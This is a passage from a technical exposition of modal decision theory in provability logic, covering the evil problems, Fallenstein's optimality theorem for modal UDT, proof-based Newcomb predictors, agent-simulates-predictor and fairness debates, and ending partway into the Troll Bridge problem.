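As in the previous section, a modal decision problem is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, and a modal decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each action, with every variable inside □. GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. We write a problem as P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a) and a theory as T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), where a is short for the variables a₁, …, aₘ and u is short for u₁, …, uₙ. The variable aᵢ means "the agent takes action i", and uⱼ means "the agent gets outcome j". Outcomes are numbered from best to worst, and equally good outcomes share a number. An agent is a list A₁, …, Aₘ of the same kind as a theory, but without variables.

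If a and b are two lists of the same length, let a ↔ b mean that each formula in a is equivalent to the corresponding formula in b. A problem is *provably extensional* if

GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

In words, GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

Newcomb's problem meets this condition if the predictor runs the agent. The big box is then full exactly when a holds, where a means "the agent takes one box". Since a appears only outside □, the condition is a tautology of propositional logic.

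Now suppose that the predictor fills the big box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes one box (□a). One agent always takes one box. Another takes one box if PA is consistent and both boxes otherwise. PA is consistent, so both agents take one box. PA proves that the first agent does so, and that agent gets a million. By Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove that the second agent does so, and that agent gets nothing. The two agents take the same action but receive different payoffs, so this problem is not extensional.

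GL's substitution rule does not make every problem extensional. As Fallenstein explains in *A primer on provability logic*, if GL proves that two formulas are equivalent, we can replace one with the other anywhere, even inside □. In this example, ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are both true, but GL does not prove that they are equivalent, so the rule does not apply.

Requiring problems to be provably extensional also excludes some that are extensional. In one world from the discussion of the chicken rule, action 1 pays 10, or 0 if PA proves that the agent does not take it. Every agent that actually takes action 1 gets 10, so only the action matters. GL does not prove that only the action matters, because the claim fails at level 1. An agent that chooses action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise takes action 2 at level 0. The sentence "PA proves that it does not take action 1" therefore holds at level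 1, where the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 10 at the same level.

A provably extensional problem amounts to a table with one outcome for each action. Its formulas may contain □, so the table can differ from one level to the next, but it stops changing at some level. Let f(i) be the outcome that the final table gives for action i.

### A fair problem that one theory fails

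In 2012 a LessWrong contributor writing as drnickbone described problems of this kind that still put a chosen theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), at a disadvantage. TDT is an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs.

Before the agent arrives, Omega simulates an agent that uses TDT and faces this same problem. Omega puts 1,000,000 in the big box if the simulated agent takes one box, and nothing if it takes both. The small box holds 1,000 as usual. An agent that uses TDT reasons that it and the simulated agent will choose alike, so it takes one box and gets 1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box and that the big box is therefore full, so it takes both and gets 1,001,000. If Omega put just under 1,000,000 in the small box instead, the other agents would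 get almost twice as much as the agent that uses TDT.

Omega runs the same simulation whatever theory the choosing agent uses, so the boxes have the same contents for every agent, and the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes.

Some readers thought that the problem still discriminates against TDT, though less openly. One imagined an agent just like TDT except that Omega does not recognize it as a duplicate, and claimed that this agent would take both boxes and win. Another replied that what matters is whether the agent itself concludes that it must choose as the simulated agent does, not whether Omega considers it a duplicate. This reply seems right, since Omega never compares the two agents.

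Drnickbone asked whether an agent with TDT could escape the problem by rewriting itself as a causal agent. A reader answered that this would gain the agent nothing, because the simulated agent would also rewrite itself and take both boxes. The big box would then be empty, and the real agent would get only 1,000.

Choosing at random does not help much either. In drnickbone's second problem there are ten boxes, and the agent may take one. Omega runs many simulations of a TDT agent and puts a million in the box that this agent is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered such box if there is a tie. The TDT agent has at most a 10% chance of taking that box. Its best policy is to choose all ten boxes with equal probability, which leads Omega to put the million in box 1. Any other agent can work this out, take box 1 and win for certain. With more boxes, the TDT agent's chance of winning can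 be made arbitrarily low.

A problem proposed in the comments shows why the simulated agent must be fixed. Omega simulates *whoever is choosing* between two boxes and puts 100 in the box that the simulated agent leaves. No deterministic agent can get the 100, so the problem gives no reason to prefer one deterministic theory to another. In drnickbone's problems, the simulated theory is fixed, and it does badly while very simple agents do well.

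### The construction in modal logic

The same argument works against any theory, and Fallenstein turned it into a theorem about modal decision theories. Let T be any such theory, for problems with at least two actions and at least two outcomes. The "evil" problem for T gives the best outcome to agents that act differently from T and the second-best outcome to agents that act as T does:

- P₁(a) is ¬(a ↔ B)
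- P₂(a) is a ↔ B
- Pⱼ(a) is ⊥ for every other outcome j

Here B is the list of formulas that describes what T does in this same problem. The problem mentions B and B depends on the problem, but such a B exists because T's variables all lie inside □. The fixed-point theorem then gives a variable-free list B that satisfies B ↔ T(P(B)). This fixed point is unique, so B describes what T does when it faces P.

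T therefore acts as B does and gets the second-best outcome. An agent that always takes a certain other action gets the best outcome. The problem is provably extensional because the action variables occur only outside □. B does contain boxes, but they concern T, not the agent that is choosing.

For every modal decision theory there is a provably extensional problem in which some constant agent does better, so no single theory is best on all such problems. Constant agents have very simple evil problems of their own. For example, an agent that always takes action 2 fails if action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 5.

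We can write out the evil problem for modal UDT itself. Suppose the agent has two actions, checks action 1 first and reasons in PA. It gets 10 if it differs from B and 5 if it matches. Since it always matches B, an action provably leads to 10 only if PA refutes the action. With A for "the agent takes action 1", its formula reduces to

A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A,

which is the formula from Newcomb's problem, so in the actual numbers the agent takes action 1. Here this gets it 5, and an agent that always takes action 2 gets 10.

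Whether the agent is making a mistake is debatable. Fallenstein distinguishes what would happen if a different agent were in this one's place from what would happen if this agent acted differently. A different agent could get 10. But PA proves that this agent's action matches B, and hence that it gets 5 whichever action it takes, so by its own reasoning it could not have done better. The optimality theorem uses the first comparison, which is more demanding.

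### The optimality theorem

In November 2014, Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can nevertheless get the best outcome in any given problem of this kind, provided that it reasons in a strong enough theory. (Kenny Easwaran, Fallenstein and Soares had earlier proved a version for limited proof length.)

**Optimality theorem.** For every provably extensional decision problem, there is a true formula φ without variables such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get in that problem.

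PA+φ is PA with φ as an additional axiom. It proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so we can still describe the agent in GL by changing each of its questions from □(action → outcome) to □(φ → (action → outcome)). The agent now checks its conditionals only at the lower levels where φ holds.

The proof first finds a suitable φ and then follows the agent's search.

1. For each action i and outcome j, consider the sentence "an agent that always takes action i gets outcome j". We obtain it from Pⱼ(a) by putting ⊤ for aᵢ and ⊥ for the other variables. It has no variables left, so its truth value settles at some level. For each i, exactly one of these sentences is true in the actual numbers, namely the one for j = f(i).
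2. Choose n so large that all these sentences have settled by level n. Let φ be the axiom that turns PA into PA+n, which is true if PA is sound. The sentences that are true in the actual numbers hold at every level from n upward, so PA+n proves the whole table f.
3. Suppose that modal UDT takes action i. It then agrees with the agent that always takes action i, and since the problem is provably extensional, both get the same outcome. By step 2, this outcome is f(i). The argument can be carried out in PA+n, which therefore proves "if I take action i, I get outcome f(i)" for every action i.
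4. Let j* be the best outcome in the table. By step 3, some action provably leads to j*. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, so it finds a proof by the time it has finished with j*.
5. Suppose it finds a proof earlier, that some action i leads to an outcome better than j*. Then it takes action i. The conditional it proved is true, because PA+n is sound, so the agent gets that better outcome. But every agent that takes action i gets f(i), which is no better than j*. So no such proof exists, and the agent gets j*.

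Spurious proofs cause no trouble here because step 5 depends only on whether the conditional is true of the action the agent takes, not on how the agent proved it.

Fallenstein's original proof put the table into φ, as the conjunction of the true sentences from step 1. This makes step 2 unnecessary, but each problem then needs a special axiom containing its solution. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff later found the simpler choice of φ. According to a comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, a strong enough consistency axiom decides every such formula, so the special axioms are unnecessary. The comment first calls this an unpublished folk theorem, then traces it to George Boolos, who wrote a standard book on provability logic. Fallenstein also verified that the optimality result holds for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

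The evil problem for modal UDT in PA shows how the extra axiom helps. The formula for B settles at level 2, so by the theorem, the agent should use PA+2. The table compares the two agents in this problem.

| Level | Modal UDT in PA takes | Action that pays 10 | Modal UDT in PA+2 takes | Payoff in PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 and above | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

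The axiom of PA+2 fails at levels 0 and 1, so the agent ignores what happens there. Up to level 2 it has nothing to check, so every conditional counts as provable and it takes action 1, the first on its list. At level 3 it checks level 2, where action 1 led to 5, so it rejects the claim that action 1 leads to 10. The corresponding claim about action 2 holds from level 2 upward, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 10.

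It matters that φ is true. With the false axiom □⊥, modal UDT considers only what holds at level 0. In Newcomb's problem, if its list of outcomes includes 1,001,000 and it checks one-boxing first, it takes one box at level 0. At every higher level it proves that if it takes both boxes, it gets 1,001,000, because this implication is vacuously true at level 0, where it doesn't take both. So it takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

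### Doing as well as a given rival

The theorem requires a theory that proves the whole table, which is more than the agent needs to match a particular competitor. Christiano suggested a stronger version, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves it. Let T be any modal decision theory and P any provably extensional problem. If φ is true and PA+φ proves which action T takes in P and which outcome T gets, then modal UDT in PA+φ does at least as well in P as T does.

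Suppose PA+φ proves that T takes action i and gets outcome j. Since the problem is provably extensional, PA+φ also proves that modal UDT would get j if it took action i. The search therefore stops at this conditional or an earlier one, and earlier conditionals concern outcomes at least as good as j. The conditional it stops at is true, so modal UDT gets an outcome at least as good as T's. The original theorem is the case where T always takes the best action.

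This version also clarifies an objection to the evil problems. A commenter under Fallenstein's formal treatment argued that they rely on a computational trick. To do better than UDT, the rival must first work out what UDT does, so it has to think for longer, and an agent that thinks for longer unsurprisingly does better. The commenter suggested that the UDT agent could do equally well if it were told what the rival had decided.

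The commenter soon withdrew the suggestion because of a variant of drnickbone's first problem. In that variant, Omega simulates a UDT agent that has been told the causal agent takes both boxes. The real UDT agent has the same information, so it still expects to choose as the simulated one does. It takes one box and gets 1,000,000, while the causal agent gets 1,001,000.

Christiano's version does not fail in this case, because it requires the agent to prove the rival's outcome as well as its action. Suppose we also told the UDT agent and its simulated counterpart that the causal agent gets 1,001,000. Both would then conclude that taking both boxes pays 1,001,000, and would take them. Omega would leave the big box empty, and the causal agent would get only 1,000, making our statement false. So nobody can truthfully give the UDT agent this information in this problem.

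The same reasoning applies to every evil problem. If φ is true, PA+φ cannot prove which action yields 10 in the evil problem for modal UDT in PA+φ. If it could, the agent would take an action that yields 10, but in its own evil problem it always gets 5. Like a Gödel sentence, the correct answer is true and provable in a stronger theory, but not in PA+φ.

### Why the two theorems do not conflict

Modal UDT in PA+φ is a different decision theory for each φ. By the optimality theorem, each problem has a φ with which modal UDT solves it, but the choice of φ may depend on the problem. Once a theory is fixed, including its φ, the negative theorem guarantees a problem that defeats it. Both theorems can hold, just as every number has a larger one although no number is larger than all others.

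With two actions and payoffs of 10 and 5, modal UDT in PA+n faces its own evil problem by taking action 1 up to level n, action 2 at level n+1, and action 1 from level n+2 upward. PA+(n+2) is therefore strong enough to solve the problem. The agent in PA+2 solves the evil problem for PA but fails its own, which the agent in PA+4 solves, and the sequence continues this way without end. An agent that always takes action 2 gets 10 in every problem of this sequence, but this is little reason to favor it, since it does no reasoning and fails whenever action 1 is simply better.

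### Choosing the theory

The optimality theorem leaves the choice of φ to the designer, who has to know the problem to choose it. One could object that a designer who understands the problem that well does not need UDT and could just build an agent that always takes the best action. This is a strong objection to the original proof, because its φ contains the whole table of outcomes.

The objection has less force against the simplified version. The designer needs only a single number n, and any larger number works equally well for the same problem. A bound on n is easy to find. A formula with k different □ statements settles by level k. Modal UDT in PA+k therefore gets the best outcome in every provably extensional problem whose formulas contain at most k different □ statements after we substitute a constant agent. The designer does not have to know which of these problems the agent will face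 or what the best action is. For problems without any □, such as Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, PA is enough.

This is a substantial guarantee, but the designer still has to know how complicated the problem may be, so it would be convenient if the agent could raise n by itself. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" version of modal UDT, which moves to a stronger theory each time a search for a proof fails. Its later searches can use the consistency of the earlier theories to prove that the earlier searches failed. However, it makes only as many searches as there are pairs of an action and an outcome, so the strength of its last theory is fixed in advance. It is still a single modal decision theory with an evil problem of its own.

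A designer could instead give the agent the axioms of PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and all the later theories at once. The combined theory is sound if PA is, and it proves the true table for every provably extensional modal problem. An agent that searches for proofs in it gets the best outcome in all of these problems. This does not contradict the negative theorem, because the agent is no longer a modal decision theory. The □ of GL stands for provability in PA, and GL can express provability in PA plus a single formula φ, but not in PA plus this infinite list of axioms. In a richer language that can describe the new agent, drnickbone's construction still works against it.

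How much this should worry a designer depends on which problems occur. One reader of drnickbone's post thought it was better to ask that than to ask whether the problems are fair. An evil problem has to specify exactly what one particular theory does in that problem and reward every agent that does something else. An environment would rarely have this form by accident, although an opponent with the agent's source code could create it on purpose. Problems in which someone predicts the agent by proving things about it seem much more likely, but they are generally not provably extensional, so the optimality theorem does not cover them.

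## Predictors that rely on proofs about the agent

A predictor that runs the agent is always right, because it computes what the agent computes. Most predictors would have to reason about the agent instead, and such reasoning can fail to reach an answer. In GL, the only change is that A, for "the agent takes one box", becomes □A in the world's formulas. The optimality theorem generally gives no guarantee once □A appears, and in Newcomb's problem modal UDT then does not get the million.

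### Newcomb's problem with □A

Omega now fills the big box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. An agent can now take one box and find it empty, so the list of outcomes is 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. As before, modal UDT checks one-boxing first for each outcome, and one-boxing is also its default action.

| Level | First check that succeeds | Action | Big box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
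| 0 | □(one → 1,001,000) | one box | full | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | □(two → 1,001,000) | two boxes | full | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | □(two → 1,001,000) | two boxes | empty | 1,000 |
| 3 | □(one → 1,000,000) | one box | empty | 0 |
| 4 and above | none | default (one box) | empty | 0 |

At level 0 every □ statement holds. The agent's first check therefore succeeds, and so does Omega's search for a proof of one-boxing.

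At level 1 both searches depend on level 0. The agent took one box there and got 1,000,000, which rules out "one → 1,001,000". It did not take two boxes there, so "two → 1,001,000" is vacuously true, and the agent takes both boxes. Omega's condition still holds, because the agent took one box at the only lower level, so the box is full and the agent gets 1,001,000.

At level 2 the agent takes both boxes again, since doing so paid 1,001,000 at level 1. But □A now fails because A is false at level 1, so the box is empty, and it stays empty at every higher level.

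At level 3, the claim about two-boxing fails because level 2 is a counterexample, so the agent checks "one → 1,000,000" next. This check succeeds, because level 0 is the only earlier level where the agent took one box, and the payoff there was 1,000,000. The agent takes one box, and the box is empty.

No check can succeed from level 4 upward, because one-boxing pays 1,000,000 at level 0 but 0 at level 3, and two-boxing pays 1,001,000 at level 1 but 1,000 at level 2. PA therefore proves no particular payoff for either action, and the agent takes its default action, which pays 0 if the default is one-boxing and 1,000 if it is two-boxing. An agent that always one-boxes gets 1,000,000.

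When its default is one-boxing, modal UDT takes one box in the standard model of arithmetic. PA+3 proves this, but Omega relies on proofs in PA, which does not prove it.

The order of the checks matters more here than in the ordinary problem. If the agent checks two-boxing first, it takes two boxes at levels 0 and 1, getting 1,001,000 at level 0 and 1,000 at level 1. At level 2 it takes one box and gets 0. From level 3 on, the only conditional it can prove is that one-boxing pays 0. That proof leads it to take one box, since it can't prove any payoff for two-boxing.

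A stronger theory does not solve the agent's problem. If the agent searches for proofs in PA+n, it takes one box up to level n, and then the rest of the table follows, shifted up by n levels. Strengthening Omega doesn't help either. If Omega uses PA+100 and the agent uses PA, the box stays full up to level 100 whatever the agent does. The agent takes both boxes from level 1 to level 101, and the box is empty from level 101 on.

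### Two problems that no modal theory can both win

A pair of very simple problems limits what any modal decision theory can achieve, including any designed to improve on modal UDT. Each problem has two actions, a and ¬a, and two outcomes, good and bad.

- In problem 1, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes a.
- In problem 2, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes ¬a.

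For each problem, some constant agent wins, but no modal decision theory wins both. A modal decision theory has all its variables inside □, so at level 0 its formulas have the same truth values in every problem, and it takes the same action at that level in both problems. PA proves that an agent takes a given action only if the agent takes it at every level, including level 0. So if PA proves that the theory takes a in problem 1, the theory also takes a at level 0 in problem 2, and PA can't prove that it takes ¬a in problem 2.

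PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, the theory acts the same way in both problems. If PA also proved that the theory acts differently in them, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

This is a worse result for decision theory than the "evil" problems of the previous section. Those differ for each theory, so a stronger axiom always solved the last one. Here the same pair defeats every modal decision theory, including modal UDT in PA+φ for every φ. The difficulty is that PA can verify a successful proof search but not, in general, a failed one. An agent that responds to its problem must act differently when a search fails, and a predictor confined to PA then can't prove what the agent does.

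### Stronger predictors

The obvious remedy is to give the predictor a stronger theory than the agent's. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it can confirm that some of the agent's proof searches fail. One might expect PA+100 to be able to predict an agent that makes only a few searches.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts of a conjecture of this kind about the escalating agent, which moves to the next theory in the series after each failed search. The conjecture covered worlds whose payoff depends simply on the agent's action and on which action PA+m proves it takes, where m exceeds the number of searches. Its two parts were that the predictor would be right and that the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction.

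The counterexample to the first part has two actions, α and β. Action β yields 5. Action α yields 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and 0 otherwise, so the agent can get 10 only if the predictor is wrong.

1. Does α lead to 10? If the agent found a proof, it would take α, and α would really pay 10. PA+100 would then have proved, falsely, that the agent takes β. Since PA+100 is sound, there is no such proof.
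2. Does β lead to 10, or α to 5? Neither is a possible combination, and both checks fail.
3. Does β lead to 5? It does, and the agent takes β.

This is the right choice, but PA+100 cannot prove that the agent makes it. At every level up to 100, PA+100 counts as inconsistent, so "PA+100 proves that the agent takes β" holds automatically and α pays 10. The agent's first check therefore succeeds at these levels, and the agent takes α. PA+100 proves only what holds at every level from 100 upward, and the agent still takes α at level 100. The agent switches to β at level 102, so PA+102 would be strong enough for this world. But a world's definition can always refer to whichever theory its predictor uses.

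The second part reverses the payoffs of α, which now pays 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β and 10 otherwise. To prove that α leads to 10, the agent would have to prove that its taking α rules out a PA+100 proof that it takes β. Its first search fails because it uses a theory far too weak to show that PA+100 is consistent, and the agent ends up taking β for 5. The predictor is right this time, and an agent that always takes α gets 10. This is the same world that caused problems for the oracle agent with its chicken rule, except that PA+100 replaces PA. Escalating to stronger theories doesn't help, because the agent looks for a proof that α leads to 10 in its first search, when its theory is weakest.

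The post suggests a predictor that uses PA plus all true Π₁ sentences. A Π₁ sentence states that every number has some property that a computer can check one number at a time. "No number encodes a proof of φ" is an example, so whenever the agent's search for a proof fails, this predictor would have that fact as an axiom. It is as much an idealisation as the provability oracle, since no program can list its axioms.

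A comment under the post proposes that the predictor has to be stronger when the agent has more actions to choose from. Suppose there are N actions, each with a problem that rewards the agent exactly when PA+M proves that it takes that action. The commenter thinks some decision theory wins all N problems if and only if M ≥ N − 1. For two actions, PA+1 would then be enough, and the winning agent would take one action if a proof search succeeds and the other if it fails.

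The comment gives only a sketch. The claim appears to fail for modal decision theories, which can respond to a problem only through what is provable about its outcomes. Up to level M, all N predictors reward the agent whatever it does, so the problems are indistinguishable. A theory therefore takes the same action in all of them at level M, and PA+M can't prove that it takes different ones. On this argument, no such theory wins even two of the problems, however large M is. The commenter's agent works if it can also search for proofs about the text of the problem, such as "this is problem 3". From level 1 upward only the true label is provable, so PA+1 would be enough for any number of actions.

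### Agent simulates predictor

In all these cases the agent cannot independently find out what the predictor did. In April 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a case, now known as "agent simulates predictor", in which it can. Slepnev published it the following year in *Example decision theory problem*, where Drescher credits Dai and others with earlier versions based on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

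The predictor in this version of Newcomb's problem has modest computing power and cannot simulate the agent, but it knows in general terms that the agent uses UDT and how powerful the agent is. The agent can simulate the predictor in full, and does so to learn the prediction. It then regards the contents of the big box as settled, so it takes both boxes, which pays 1,000 more than taking one whatever the prediction was. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it predicts two boxes and leaves the big one empty, and the agent gets 1,000. A less powerful agent that could not simulate the predictor, and that one-boxed for reasons the predictor understood, would get the million.

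Dai's version shows that the same problem arises without boxes. Two UDT agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. One must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, and the other has vastly more time. While the agent with more time works out what follows from its options, it is likely to find a proof of what the other agent did. It then defects, because the other agent's move no longer seems to depend on its own.

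The events in Slepnev's post don't contradict each other, because the prediction is correct throughout. One reader thought they did, since the predictor foresees the agent's choice and yet the simulated predictor behaves the same whatever the agent chooses. But the agent evaluates the choice it doesn't make in an odd way. It supposes that it takes one box while the prediction remains "two boxes", a combination that never occurs with a predictor this good.

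*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal model that separates two kinds of power, how long a proof search may run and how strong its theory is. The post compares two arrangements. In both, the agent checks outcomes from best to worst, as modal UDT does.

In the arrangement that works, Omega searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a length limit N. The agent's run is finite, so if it takes one box, PA can prove this by checking the run. ZFC also proves that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the agent takes one box, it does. Both facts have short proofs in ZFC, so the agent can prove that the big box is full exactly when it takes one box. The search for 1,001,000 finds nothing, the search for 1,000,000 succeeds for one-boxing, and the agent gets the million. Omega also relies on proofs in the level table, but here the agent's searches have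 a length limit, so PA can verify even the ones that fail.

With the theories swapped, Omega searches proofs in ZFC up to length N, and the agent searches all proofs in PA, which requires an oracle. Omega's search is now the finite one, so PA proves what Omega predicts.

- If Omega fills the box, PA proves that taking both pays 1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
- If Omega leaves it empty, PA proves that taking both pays 1,000 and proves nothing better, and the agent takes both.

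ZFC can run through these two cases in a short proof. Omega finds the proof, predicts two boxes and leaves the big one empty.

More reasoning power hurts in the second arrangement because it lets the agent prove a theorem about the prediction that does not mention the agent's choice. In ordinary Newcomb, the agent can derive the contents of the box only by supposing that it takes a particular action, so different suppositions lead to different contents. Once PA proves outright that the box is empty, the box is empty under every supposition.

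A comment under the post notes that PA does not prove ZFC consistent, so the agent has no reason to trust Omega's proofs and is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still finds it worrying that PA proves one-boxing pays 0 without also proving that it pays 1,000,000. PA would have proved both if the agent had refuted one-boxing and then drawn conclusions from the refutation. The chicken rule does not prevent this kind of conditional, which comes directly from Omega's run.

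A reader of Slepnev's post noted that if the agent's theory and the predictor's theory each assume that the other is consistent, both are inconsistent. Suppose S and T each prove that the other is consistent. If S were inconsistent, T could prove this, and since T also proves that S is consistent, T would be inconsistent too. This argument can be carried out in S, which also proves that T is consistent, so S proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, S is therefore inconsistent, and so is T by the same argument. The reader concluded that it is arguably unfair to let only the predictor assume the other's consistency, but that without this advantage the predictor could not prove what the agent does.

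### Deciding before thinking too long

Most of the proposed answers have the agent choose before it works out the prediction. Nesov suggested that the agent might decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, so that the predictor has a chance to figure it out. Slepnev liked the idea but did not know how to formalize it in general.

Another suggestion was to let the agent reason about the length of its own proofs. It might prove that acting on any proof longer than some limit leads to 1,000 at most, and then act on a shorter one. The agent in Slepnev's formalization could find such a proof but could not respond to it, because its program acts on the best conditional it has found and has no way to ignore one that took too long to find.

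In UDT2, Dai's tentative theory, the agent chooses both which program to become and when to become it. At regular intervals it interrupts its reasoning and estimates the consequences of becoming each possible program at that moment, including the program "continue thinking and ask again later". In the Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal time, both players could become K, a program that simulates the two original agents and cooperates if and only if both become K before a deadline. If the slower thinker discovers the other player has become K, its best option is to become K too, provided the deadline has not passed. Dai thought UDT2 would also solve Drescher's problem, but was not very happy with it. UDT2 leaves the estimates to the same unspecified "mathematical intuition" as the original UDT.

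He also devised a Newcomb variant with an explicit limit on the predictor. Omega simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the big box only if the simulation outputs "one box" within that time. The agent can run for 10²⁰⁰ steps without penalty. It does best to choose one box early and leave the remaining time unused, but a theory that evaluates only outputs cannot represent when the choice is made. In a companion case, Omega takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps to predict which of a million boxes the agent will choose, and puts $1 million in all the others. The agent has slightly more time than Omega and does best if it is hard to predict. A fixed rule such as "decide quickly" would therefore be a poor remedy, because the agent has to use some of its time to work out which kind of case it faces.

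Later discussions put this in terms of learning. An agent could practise on many small problems of the same type before it has to act, and notice that in some of them it does better by deciding early, while a slower predictor can still follow its reasoning. If it notices too late, taking both boxes is probably the best it can do. In a more precise version for repeated play, the predictor simulates the agent in each round and succeeds as long as the agent runs no program that needs more computation than the predictor has. The agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates too. This looks like the most workable proposal, although it relies on repetition, which Drescher's problem doesn't have.

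A solution that avoids simulation also has trouble if the agent needs the simulation for something else. Suppose the agent must output a complete simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes. It could first commit to taking one box and leave the simulation to a subroutine, but it would then need a way to decide how to split its output and how much time to spend on each part.

### Is the problem fair?

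The usual defence of Newcomb's problem is that Omega responds only to what the agent decides, not to how it decides. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a forum contributor accepts this defence but doubts that it extends to Drescher's case. The predictor in that case can predict only agents below a certain complexity, so the agent's algorithm matters as well as its decision. The contributor is willing to call the problem unfair but still worth studying, since life is often unfair.

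A reader of Slepnev's post had made a related but stricter objection. The reader defined a world as a function from strategies to outcomes, and a decision theory as a function from worlds to strategies. The predictor is part of the world, so it may examine the agent's strategy but not the theory that produced it. The reader concluded that Drescher's problem is ill-posed. These definitions are coherent, but they simply rule the problem out. Dai's two variants describe worlds that someone could program, and in both the payoff depends on how long the agent takes to decide.

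Another participant in the fairness discussion had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT: one-player games written as trees of moves, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. Drescher's problem does not translate into any of them. An oracle answers every question immediately, so in these settings nobody can think longer than anybody else. The participant had found no satisfactory class for ordinary programs and considered the question open.

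On the other side, one participant proposed that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. On this view, Drescher's problem is a simplified version of a difficulty in bargaining, as in the game from an earlier section where the human confidently writes 9 and the agent, having predicted this, settles for 1. (Soares and Fallenstein credit Slepnev with that game, but a participant in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* claims to have devised it.) The contributor who had raised the question replied that greater predictive power can be a handicap among other agents. In some games, players have an incentive to eliminate anyone who becomes too rational.

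The two also disagreed about whether a theory could do well on problems like Drescher's without doing worse elsewhere. The defender of the problem argued that it could, by identifying each problem and then applying either a theory that handles problems like Drescher's or one that handles the rest. This works for a fixed collection of problems that the agent can tell apart in time, but not for all problems at once, because the combined theory has an evil problem of its own. In Drescher's case, identifying the problem also uses some of the time in which the agent needs to become predictable.

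One argument for fairness imagines a long series of such problems, with more computing power available each time, so that the agent and the predictor both know everything that happened before. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it computes. It eventually learns any regular policy the agent follows, whatever the agent's source code, so in the long run only the policy matters. The argument is weaker for an agent that knows which problem is the last. Such an agent gains nothing from being predictable after that problem, so it takes both boxes there. A predictor that anticipates this leaves the opaque box empty in the last problem, which removes the reason to one-box in the problem before it, and so on back through the series.

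## The Troll Bridge problem and the meaning of "if I did this"

An agent wants to cross a bridge that has a troll underneath. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the basic version means crossing while the agent's own theory is inconsistent. A safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10, and staying put 0.

```
def U():
    if A() == "stay":       return 0
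    if PA is inconsistent:  return -10
    return 10
```

Abram Demski told the story in this form in the 2019 post *Troll Bridge*. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks, but isn't sure, that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen came up with the troll. Eisenstat's original version is the counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture from an earlier section, with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0.

If PA is consistent, the bridge is safe, and an agent that always crosses gets 10. But modal UDT can prove that crossing leads to −10.

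### The proof that crossing is bad

Suppose the agent is modal UDT, its list of outcomes is 10, 0 and −10, and it checks crossing before staying. Let C be "the agent crosses", and let X be the sentence C → U() = −10, "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". Each line below is a theorem of PA.

1. C → □(C → U() = 10) ∨ □(C → U() = 0), from the agent's code. PA proves that staying pays 0, so the search never gets as far as −10.
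2. C ∧ □X → □¬C, from line 1, because two different payoffs for crossing refute C.
3. □¬C → □(C → U() = 10), because a false antecedent implies anything.
4. □(C → U() = 10) → C, from the agent's code, because this is the first thing it checks.
5. □¬C → □C, from lines 3 and 4 by D1, D2 and D3.
6. **C ∧ □X → □⊥**, from lines 2 and 5.
7. C ∧ □X → U() = −10, from line 6 and the code of U().
8. □X → X, which is line 7 rearranged.
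9. X, from line 8 by Löb's theorem.

The whole argument depends on line 6, the premise that if the agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad, its theory must be inconsistent. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing is bad.

The agent finds no proof that crossing yields 10 or 0, because by line 5 such a proof, together with X, would make PA inconsistent. It does find a proof that staying yields 0, so it stays.

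Demski's presentation is shorter, and readers found two gaps in it. It goes straight from two payoffs for crossing to the inconsistency of PA, and a commenter supplied the steps in between. It also applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. Another commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general, because we cannot infer A → B from A → (□B → B). The version above avoids this problem by applying the theorem to the whole conditional X, so that line 8 rests on no assumption.

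The chicken rule does not help here, because the proof of X does not begin by refuting C. The levels show that PA cannot refute C.

### The order of the search decides the answer

*Troll Bridge* does not specify how the agent breaks ties between actions, but the choice matters a great deal. The table shows what modal UDT does with each tie-breaking order.

| Level | Payoff for crossing | Crossing checked first | Staying checked first |
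|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | crosses, gets −10 | stays, gets 0 |
| 1 | 10 | stays, gets 0 | crosses, gets 10 |
| 2 and above | 10 | stays, gets 0 | crosses, gets 10 |

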